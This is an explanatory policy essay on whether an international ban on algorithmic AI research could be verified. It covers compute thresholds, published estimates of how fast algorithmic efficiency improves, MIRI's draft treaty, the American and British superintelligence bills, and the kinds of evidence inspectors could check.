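# Verifying a Ban on Algorithmic AI Research

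## Why would a ban on AI development extend to research?

Proposed bans on AI development would prohibit building AI systems more capable than existing ones, usually through an international treaty. Most would limit computer chips and the size of the calculations that developers may run on them. Some would also prohibit research into better AI methods, because a better method lets a developer build the same system with fewer chips. It is unclear whether rival states could verify compliance with a ban on research, partly because of how developers build AI systems.

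### Training, compute and algorithms

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Software sets the weights through training. It feeds the model large amounts of text or other data, measures the error in the model's output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. After enough repetitions, the model can write, translate or program. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that developers use to shape the behaviour of an existing model. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

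All of this takes compute, the computing power used to build or run an AI system. A training run is usually measured by its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) is far from the largest. By 2025, developers had trained an estimated 30 or so models with more than ten times as much. Developers perform these operations on AI chips, which are processors built to do many simple calculations at once. Analysts measure mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ of them, and a thousand chips would need twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

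The number of operations also depends on the method. Calculating three to the sixteenth power by repeatedly multiplying by three takes fifteen multiplications. Repeated squaring reaches the same answer in four, giving 9, 81, 6,561 and then 43,046,721. Algorithmic progress in AI means similar improvements in the methods for training and running models, which lower the compute needed for a given capability. The saving is harder to measure than in the arithmetic example because two models are never exactly alike, so researchers have to compare them by their test scores.

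### What a development ban would stop

A blanket development ban prohibits advancing the general capability of AI from the day it enters into force, whether or not any system has yet shown a dangerous ability. The most detailed example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose staff expect catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The halt would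 last until researchers had solved the main safety problems, which could take decades.

Under a triggered halt, developers instead continue until a model shows an agreed warning sign, such as the ability to do AI research largely unaided, and only then do the parties stop. The attraction is that nobody gives up the benefits of better AI before there is evidence of danger. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because no one can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so the parties might notice it too late. They add that once a dangerous model exists, restricting training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control inference, which means much more intrusive checks on what people do with their chips. While the parties wait, chips spread, and states may start to build secret data centres. These are good reasons to think a late halt would be harder to verify,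 but they do not settle whether the danger justifies a ban now, and experts disagree widely about that.

Whether a ban needs to cover research depends mostly on how long it is meant to last. Better algorithms would do little to weaken a halt of a few months, but a ban meant to last decades has to remain effective despite any algorithms researchers discover in that time.

By late 2026 bans of this kind had been proposed in two legislatures but were unlikely to pass in either. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). After the November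 midterm elections, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September, and more than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister to support it, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were still considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the British bill, wanted to restrict research as well as finished systems. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to pursue the automation of AI research.

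### From chips to research

Developers make AI models from three things: data, algorithms and compute. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that compute is the easiest of the three to govern. Chips are physical objects, and they are expensive. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and training a leading model takes thousands. AI chips are also specialised, so a developer cannot simply use office computers instead, and very few firms can make them. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors could in principle follow chips from the factory to the data centre and count them there. The draft treaty would have states move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents,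 about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, into a monitored facility.

Discovering a better training method requires no factory and uses up no scarce material that an inspector could later find missing. One person can remember the idea or email it abroad, and still have it afterwards. The closest thing to a bottleneck is skilled people, whom Scher and colleagues number in the thousands or tens of thousands. People are harder to count and watch than chips, even setting aside whether anyone should watch them.

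The argument for including research is that a model's capability depends on compute, algorithms and data together, so controlling only chips, though much simpler, would leave developers free to improve the other two. For example, the largest cluster that the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities is 16 H100s. At full capacity, it would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is a long time to keep a forbidden project hidden. If someone published a method that gave the same result with a third of the operations, the cluster would finish in eight months. The treaty's limits would no longer hold back the same capability, even though neither the limits nor the number of chips had changed. An approved training run just under the compute ceiling would also produce a model that previously needed three times the compute.

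States that want to keep AI capability at the same level can either lower the compute limit each time methods improve or try to slow the improvement.

Lowering the limit works only for a while. MIRI estimates that an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so a 16-chip cluster is equivalent to between 48 and 160 home computers. After four or five successive threefold gains in efficiency, a single home computer could do the same work. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer machines and think it would be wrong to try. Their treaty therefore restricts research, though they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea".

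A weakness in this reasoning is that it treats compute and algorithms as independent. Researchers usually find out whether a method works by running experiments, which need chips, so a tight limit on compute might slow algorithmic progress without any rule about research. If useful experiments are small, this effect will be slight and the argument mostly holds, but if the important ones are large, a ban on research adds less than it seems to. Better training data also increases what a developer can get from a fixed number of FLOP, and a rule about algorithms alone would not restrict it.

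### Three ways research could undermine a ban

Scher and colleagues divide the danger from continued research into three parts.

Many small efficiency improvements add up, so each year a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of capability. By one estimate, the amount needed has historically fallen about threefold a year. This gradually weakens a compute threshold, but governments could at least track the decline and negotiate a lower threshold before the existing one failed.

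**Sudden large gains.** Progress sometimes jumps. The standard example is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies today's language models. The MIRI authors cite an estimate that it cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. After such a jump, a treaty that revises its thresholds at scheduled meetings could be badly out of date before the next one. The MIRI authors worry in particular about a discovery that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because someone could apply it to an existing model without a large training run.

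**New approaches that need little compute.** Nearly all leading systems rely on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. Another approach might reach similar capabilities with far less computing power, and a limit on chips would then hardly constrain it. This is the most speculative of the dangers. The authors think alternatives would probably need much less compute, but there is little basis for an estimate because none has yet matched deep learning in general ability.

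These dangers require different levels of enforcement. Steady gains come from the work of thousands of people, so a ban that stopped most of them would slow the erosion even if some carried on in secret. A sudden gain or a new approach could come from one small group, so inspectors who caught nine out of ten forbidden projects might still fail if the tenth succeeded. A research ban could therefore slow ordinary progress enough to be worth having and still offer little protection against a breakthrough.

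### Proving that something is not happening

Verification is how one party to an agreement gains justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. Harack and colleagues write that its purposes are to detect violations, deter states from attempting them, and let honest states show that they are honest. They explain the need for it with the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Two states may both prefer a world where neither races ahead to one where both do, but each fears being the only one to stop. Unless each can quickly detect the other's cheating and respond, racing looks like the safer choice.

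Verification does not have to be perfect for a ban to work. In 1988, the American secretary of state, George Shultz, told legislators that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" while defending a nuclear missile treaty he thought inspectors could check well enough. How reliable verification must be depends on how much harm a hidden violation could do. If a single secret project might lead to superintelligence, states will ask for a great deal of assurance.

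A state's claim that it is not doing something is the hardest kind to support. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it has no such capability or project, it would have to supply evidence about every place where one might be. In an example from Harack and colleagues that fits research closely, a state may be able to credibly account for what a particular team does, but it can hardly show that no other team is doing the forbidden work elsewhere.

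Arms inspectors have partial answers. They start from declarations, in which each state lists its relevant sites, equipment and people, because a specific statement can be proved false. They then use inspections and intelligence to look for omissions and inconsistencies. Where the forbidden activity needs a scarce input, they also track that input's supply and use. If inspectors know roughly how many AI chips the world has produced and can say what 95 per cent of them are used for, a hidden project can use at most the other 5 per cent, plus any chips a state has made in secret. This kind of accounting is a large part of why Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious work could make rules about computation in data centres verifiable, even if algorithms improve fast.

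Nobody can draw up such accounts for ideas. The total amount of AI research in the world is unknown, so inspectors cannot subtract the declared part to see how much might be hidden. Countries can declare their research and inspectors can search for more, as with weapons, but inspectors can count only the inputs to research, which are the people who do it and the chips on which they test their results.

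## How quickly do better algorithms weaken a limit on compute?

The case for banning research depends on how quickly better algorithms would weaken a limit on compute. A research ban adds little if the limit would hold for thirty years anyway, but if the limit would fail within a year, controlling chips alone achieves little. The speed is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Published estimates of this factor range from about 1.5 to 60, partly because researchers have measured different things and called them all algorithmic progress.

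### The arithmetic of a fixed limit

Call the yearly factor g. A capability that needs C operations today will need C/gᵗ operations after t years. It therefore slips under a training threshold T after

t = log(C/T) / log(g) years.

If a capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times what MIRI's draft treaty allows, better methods make up the difference in about 2.1 years at g = 3. Some existing models are closer to the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so at g = 3 a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit about fifteen months later.

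Choosing a different threshold moves these dates relatively little. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. The prohibitions in those four start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. At g = 3, improvements in algorithms would offset this thousandfold difference in a little over six years.

The same formula applies to the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a more realistic figure than full capacity, the cluster gets through about 2 × 10²³ operations a year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take it five years. If someone starts the job later, with better methods, it takes much less time to reach the same capability:

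| Yearly factor g | Years until a 10²⁵ FLOP capability fits under 10²⁴ | Five-year cluster job, if started a year later | If started two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 20 months | 7 months |
| 16 | 0.8 | 4 months | 1 week |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1 month | half a day |

The parties could respond by shrinking the largest unmonitored cluster. To keep pace with g = 3, they would have to cut it from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. At g = 16, they would have to cut it to one chip within a year. A home computer could do the work of the 16-chip cluster after four or five years at g = 3, and in under two years at g = 16.

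Software that keeps chips busier also shortens the cluster's job, but it doesn't change the number of operations and so doesn't affect the threshold. The speedup is limited because utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent, so a cluster running at 40 per cent can get at most 2.5 times faster this way.

### Where the estimates come from

MIRI's figure of three comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) gathered results for language models published between 2012 and 2023. They had usable data on 231 models, all of which had taken the same kind of test, predicting the next word in standard collections of text. Researchers already had a formula, called a scaling law, that relates a model's error on this test to its number of weights N and the amount of text D used to train it:

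error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Ho and colleagues added time to the formula, so that each passing year has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors. They fit these factors to the results. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the product of the two factors gives the yearly saving in compute. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a g of 1.8 to 6.3.

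The 7.2-fold saving from the transformer comes from the same data. Ho and colleagues compared 103 transformers with 127 models of other designs, and their interval for the saving runs from 3.3-fold to 45.7-fold. They also warned against reading too much into the long-run trend, which implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over nine years. They had not observed a gain of that size in their data.

That work covered only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers now get much of their improvement from post-training, which includes fine-tuning and practice on problems with checkable answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, captured some of this by combining 38 tests into a single scale and rating 179 models on it. Models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so the researchers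 compared them to estimate how much capability extra compute adds. They attributed the remaining improvement over time to better methods and data. Their central estimate was a factor of 6 a year among the most capable models, and 9 among those that used compute most efficiently. Only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data, and the estimate of 6 could be anything from 1 to 50 depending on the family used.

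Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's treaty, used a more direct method in December 2025. He chose a capability level, listed each model that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them, then did the same for other levels. The median estimate was that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average gave a factor of about 60, which is the top of the range that Barnett (2026) cites in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Scher's own forecast was a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

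A trend line drawn through only two or three models can give absurd results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that one of Scher's capability levels implies a 30,000-fold improvement a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with around a fifth of the compute, a pace that would amount to a 240-million-fold improvement a year. The average of 60 is sensitive to cases like these, so the median is probably the better guide.

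Epoch AI reviewed all these estimates in February 2026 and settled on a best guess of 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. The reviewer had worked on the 2024 paper and accepted the serious objection that its method assumes every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given date. Dropping that assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. As a check, the reviewer compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer model that used about the same training compute and does far better on a general knowledge test. That comparison suggests a rate between 2× and 5× a year.

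### Catching up with the frontier

Some of the spread in estimates comes from mixing two kinds of algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to match a capability that some developer has already reached. Frontier progress improves the most capable models at a given amount of compute. Catching up is probably faster, because the leader has shown that the goal is reachable and its model can help train the followers' models.

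In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. Analysts usually count only the compute used to train the small model, so distillation looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency even though someone first had to train the large model. Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify from their 2025 estimate, while Scher included distilled models.

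The relevant rate depends on what a treaty is meant to prevent. If the parties want to stop anyone from reproducing an existing model's abilities on a small unmonitored cluster, a catch-up rate of 10 or 20 is plausible, because the draft treaty leaves existing models in use and they can act as teachers. The parties may instead want to prevent a system more capable than any that exists, and its developers would have no teacher to copy. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach known capabilities, but Epoch AI notes that it does not make higher ones reachable with the same compute. MIRI's main concern is superintelligence, which nobody has built, so the highest catch-up figures probably overstate how quickly its compute threshold would stop working.

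Training models to do well on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare them, also inflates the estimates. It raises scores by more than general ability, so the saving in compute looks larger than it is. Epoch AI would lower the figures only slightly for this, since models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. The estimates also err in the other direction, because they capture the gains from post-training poorly. Few developers publish how much compute they spend on it. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute.

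*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also gives a figure of about threefold a year, but for the price of using finished models. It found that the price of getting a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, and it attributes roughly threefold of that to algorithms after accounting for competition and cheaper hardware. Cheaper inference does not reduce the compute needed for a forbidden training run.

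### How much of the progress is better data?

Most of these estimates count cleaner or better-chosen training text as algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the measured gain comes from better data, but noted that new training methods had recently begun to contribute more.

In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by training small models, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, on combinations of training recipes and text collections. They used one published recipe and one public collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. Replacing both cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about five years, compared with two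 at g = 3.

Patel and Han list several reasons why 1.57 may be too low. Some methods help only in larger runs, their tests were easy, and they did not study text written by AI systems. On the other hand, the data gains might be smaller for large models, which can handle messy text. Most of the collections were also selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers cannot keep refining a fixed archive indefinitely.

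### Does progress depend on scale?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. In small models, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

The team started with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a modern model with an older equivalent and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same score. The components included the rule for adjusting the weights and the way the model keeps track of word order. Most of the newer components had cut compute by less than a factor of two. The team also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Together, all the changes cut compute by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates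 for innovations the team had not tested, including better data, brought the total to about 76, which left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

Their explanation is that some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage grows with the compute used. To test this, they trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, none with more than 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest score, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2017 training budgets gives a factor of about 77. Most other changes showed no such pattern. A transformer with its newer components removed improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one.

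The 77 is far above the 7.2 that Ho and colleagues found in 2024. The two estimates use different baselines. Ho and colleagues also assumed steady yearly progress on top of the transformer's effect, so they probably attributed part of the transformer's growing advantage to later inventions.

The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. An influential rule from 2020 devoted too much compute to model size. Researchers revised it in 2022, in work known as Chinchilla, after its model. The old rule wasted a small share of the compute in small runs and a larger share in large ones.

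Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical 2023 budget for a notable model. At that scale, the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. Together they give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, make up 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only twentyfold, or roughly 1.3-fold a year.

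An estimate can therefore show steady progress even when nobody is inventing anything. If developers had kept one transformer design and only trained larger versions each year, their efficiency compared with an LSTM would appear to grow by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with size. There would be no growth at all if the comparison were with an ordinary transformer.

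### What would happen under a compute cap?

Training budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. If a treaty froze them, developers could no longer gain from applying known methods at ever larger scale. They would also find it harder to discover new scale-dependent methods, whose value may not show up in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

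The research organisation Forethought estimated the effect in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using figures from an earlier version of the same study. With growing budgets, efficiency had doubled about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP it would have doubled every 13 months, which makes g about 1.9. Nearly all of that came from adopting the transformer, which developers cannot do again. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than MIRI assumed, which weakens the case for banning research.

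Forethought also thinks the study may understate how much depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assigned a fixed twofold gain to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word. Other researchers have found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that increase with compute.

The nanochat project provides a rough check from outside these experiments. It matches GPT-2, a model from 2019, for about $73 in computing costs, compared with around $43,000 for the original. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay that builds on the scale-dependence results, splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering. The split is guesswork, but if the hardware figure is about right, the other three factors together cut the cost of reaching a fixed and fairly low level of capability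 a hundredfold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

Epoch AI finds the scale-dependence argument plausible but the evidence thin. The LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the conclusions about large models extrapolate from them by about five orders of magnitude. The team did not run its own experiments on data or post-training. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over the preceding year with little growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

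A run at the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would also use more than ten million times the compute of the LSTM experiments and about 77 times the 2023 budget in the extrapolation. Developers working just under the cap would keep nearly all the benefit of the transformer and other known methods, so the rate of 1.3 a year for tiny models is a poor forecast of progress under the treaty. A rate between 1.5 and 3 for new capabilities seems more reasonable, though no one has observed research under a cap.

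At those rates, a tenfold margin lasts between two and six years. Barnett, using the range of 3 to 60, expects governments to need some restrictions on research if they want to hold AI back for more than a few months. If the lower figures are right, governments could wait longer before restricting research, but better algorithms would still weaken a halt meant to last decades. An improvement of 1.57 times a year compounds to about 8,000-fold over twenty years. Even the 1.24 times a year that Patel and Han measured for training recipes alone would compound to 74-fold.

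Gains also arrive less evenly than an average rate suggests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers made up 72 per cent of the progress they could account for, again on a logarithmic scale. A cap may make the next such discovery less likely, but it cannot rule one out, since the modern transformer was already almost eight times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest comparisons. Forethought adds that if each range of compute has its own undiscovered methods, past progress is a weak guide to what remains. A new method that cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 would shorten the unmonitored cluster's five-year job to just over eight months as soon as its owner adopted it. With a factor of 45.7, the top of the interval for the transformer, the job would take less than six weeks.

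## Which research would be prohibited, and who would decide?

A research ban would have to distinguish work on better AI methods from the rest of computer science clearly enough for researchers to obey it and inspectors to check compliance. The treaty drafts and bills published so far define prohibited research very differently, and the most detailed one leaves the hardest choices to a committee.

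### MIRI's Article VIII

In the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, the main rules on research are in Article VIII. It restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify, and it lists four kinds:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capability towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute it needs
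- training methods that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or get around the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The chip rules protect hardware monitoring. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a secret data centre full of them would be harder to find.

Restricted research is either controlled or banned. Governments must monitor controlled research and let the agreement's technical body review it. They must prevent banned research, and they may not fund, host, teach, publish or supply chips for it anywhere. The rule is this broad because a project can span several countries. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, each of the three governments would have to stop the part within its reach.

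Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, is exempt as long as it does not advance general cognitive ability.

Article VIII gives no criterion for deciding whether restricted research is controlled or banned. The technical body's Research Controls division makes that decision, and it can also change what counts as restricted. Until the division published its decisions, a researcher could work out roughly which topics were restricted but not which were banned.

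The words "significantly" and "dramatically" are also open to dispute. Scher and colleagues defend their FLOP thresholds partly by arguing that numbers prevent disputes over what a treaty's words mean, citing a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Article VIII contains no such number. In their commentary on it, they describe a stricter ban than the article does, writing that it would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train.

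The difference matters because most individual improvements are modest. Ten improvements that each cut compute by a factor of 1.2 would together cut it about sixfold, if their effects multiplied fully. A rule against only dramatic gains would therefore miss much of the steady progress that MIRI wants to stop, but extending it to all gains would cover a large part of machine learning.

### The book's draft and an earlier treaty

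The November text revises a broader version that accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The research rules in Article VIII of that earlier version cover any improvement, however small, to the methods behind the most capable models if it makes those models more capable or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Because the rules cover efficiency in use, a programmer who made an existing chatbot run faster on the same chips could be doing restricted research.

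The book's draft also restricts any training method designed for consumer hardware. It restricts all AI research outside machine learning too, including decades-old approaches such as programs that reason with hand-written rules. The November agreement would restrict approaches outside machine learning only if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the book If Anyone Builds It, has the advantage of naming techniques. It defines the relevant methods as including network architectures, optimisers (the rules for adjusting weights), the selection and generation of data, and ways of dividing work among chips. It leaves out prompting (writing instructions for a finished model) because prompting does not change the weights. The November agreement keeps this definition but words its main research restriction differently.

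An earlier draft treaty for a global cap on compute defined "algorithmic improvement" even more broadly, as any advance in AI techniques that reduced the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that made AI more capable. But the treaty didn't prohibit such advances. Instead, its members would meet at least once a year to review the compute threshold. A very broad definition does little harm there, because researchers wouldn't face prison for work that falls within it.

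### Do the American and British bills reach research?

The American bill defines what it forbids mainly by a system's capabilities. In their summary, Sanders and Casar describe superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary does not mention research into algorithms.

The bill as introduced goes further, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving humans, modifying its own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according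 to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies would have to submit their plans to a new federal department before starting development.

These provisions restrict research only indirectly. They would prohibit a laboratory from building an AI system that automates AI research, and investors from funding it. A mathematician who published a faster training method would not have built or funded such a system, even if the method later helped someone else build one.

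Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. That bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it, according to Reason.

ControlAI's draft of the British bill would restrict research directly. It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Alex Sobel's bill uses nearly the same words, as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The draft also creates a category of "precursor accelerants", which are scientific or technological objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. Anyone who intentionally pursued one could face life imprisonment.

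The draft requires ministers to specify only one accelerant, automated AI research. People could still look for better algorithms themselves, and could use AI to do it if a person specified or approved the objectives and methods before each material stage. An inspector could check for records of approval, but the records would not show whether the person had understood the work or simply signed it off. The draft's rules on dangerous AI skills disregard human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its definition of automated research has no such safeguard.

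The British bill would let ministers add more accelerants by regulation, if Parliament approved. More efficient training could plausibly qualify, so the bill could become a general ban on algorithmic research without a new act.

### What an inspector could check

A ban can define forbidden research by its outcome, purpose or methods. It can also list approved methods and forbid the rest. The choice determines what evidence an inspector needs.

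An outcome rule comes closest to targeting what people fear. An inspector can apply it to a finished system by testing what the system can do, but by then a dangerous system would already exist. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. Predicting the effect of a new idea is even harder. An inspector could train small models with and without a new method and compare the results, but this would miss scale-dependent innovations, whose value appears mainly in larger runs.

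Outcome rules also face a legal objection, which is that people need to be able to tell before they act whether something is a crime, and an outcome may be unknown until the work is complete. The penalties in both bills are severe. The American bill provides for up to 20 years in prison, and its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, according to Reason. ControlAI's draft also covers recklessness. If someone's work materially improves an AI system's ability to hack computers, for example, the court presumes that the work carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping others to develop it. Prosecutors would still have to show that the person had failed to consider the risk or had unreasonably gone ahead, but the presumption is based on a result the person may not have foreseen.

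Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the American bill, argues that the bill's definition already covers existing AI. In September the sponsors said that current models could automate research to build smarter AI, which is one of the forbidden traits. The magazine also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had earlier, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable. The sponsors may be happy to stop such systems, since they also want to pause advanced AI, but a court would need a clearer test than "greatly" to decide which systems are covered.

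Under a purpose rule, an inspector would look at grant applications, budgets and researchers' stated aims. This suits the exemption for medical or industrial AI. But people can misdescribe their aims, and even honest aims are a poor guide to how a method will eventually be used. Google's paper "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate languages. A rule that exempted translation could have let through the most important algorithmic advance in the estimates above.

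In an online discussion of the November agreement, a reader suggested two ways to make purpose easier to test. One was to require researchers to declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact; "predict text" would be too broad. The other was to forbid a system if other researchers could copy it into another field and it worked well there. Inspectors could at least run the copying test themselves. That test would have covered the transformer once somebody tried it on other problems, but it would also cover many ordinary techniques, because neural networks for images, sound and text share most of their parts. Someone who helped write the agreement replied that they did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII and would probably spend a couple of months on the question.

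A rule that bans particular methods gives inspectors something specific to look for in papers and code. If a treaty forbids research on new optimisers, inspectors do not have to guess what a researcher intended or how powerful the result will be. But an optimiser for a self-driving car may be just as useful for a chatbot, so the rule would restrict a lot of harmless work. The rule also has to list the banned methods in advance, and the list may not cover an entirely new approach.

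Scher and colleagues therefore add a list of approved techniques to their agreement. Any training run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on the list, and inspectors would check the training code against it before the run. An unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. This rule is probably the easiest to check, because inspectors don't have to decide whether an unlisted method is dangerous.

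The rule on approved techniques has a weakness: it governs the use of methods more than their discovery. Training runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so someone could use them to invent and test a method without breaking the rule. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach that threshold. Article VIII might still forbid the research, but the inspectors at large training runs would not see it.

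### Sorting five pieces of research

The type of definition strongly affects which of these five examples would be prohibited: a faster attention routine, a new optimiser, a model that predicts protein shapes, an interpretability finding and a distributed training method.

Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each word to the others in a text. An exact attention routine gives the same answer as a standard one, but organises the work so that chips spend less time moving data. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, often to look for dangerous tendencies. In this example, an interpretability team notices that part of the network learns slowly, and fixing this makes training cheaper. The distributed method lets chips in different places train one model over ordinary internet connections.

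In the table, the outcome rule restricts research that greatly raises the capability of general-purpose AI or greatly cuts the compute it needs. The purpose rule restricts work that aims to improve general-purpose AI. The method rule restricts distributed training and new techniques of the kinds in the book draft's definition. The approved list contains the techniques in use when the treaty begins and applies to runs above 10²² FLOP.

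| Research | Outcome rule | Purpose rule | Method rule | Approved list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster exact attention routine | Depends whether compute means operations or chip time | Allowed if the aim is a faster narrow system | Unclear, since the architecture stays the same | Allowed if the list names techniques, not particular code |
| New optimiser | Restricted only if the gain is large | Depends on the declared use | Restricted | Not usable in large runs until approved |
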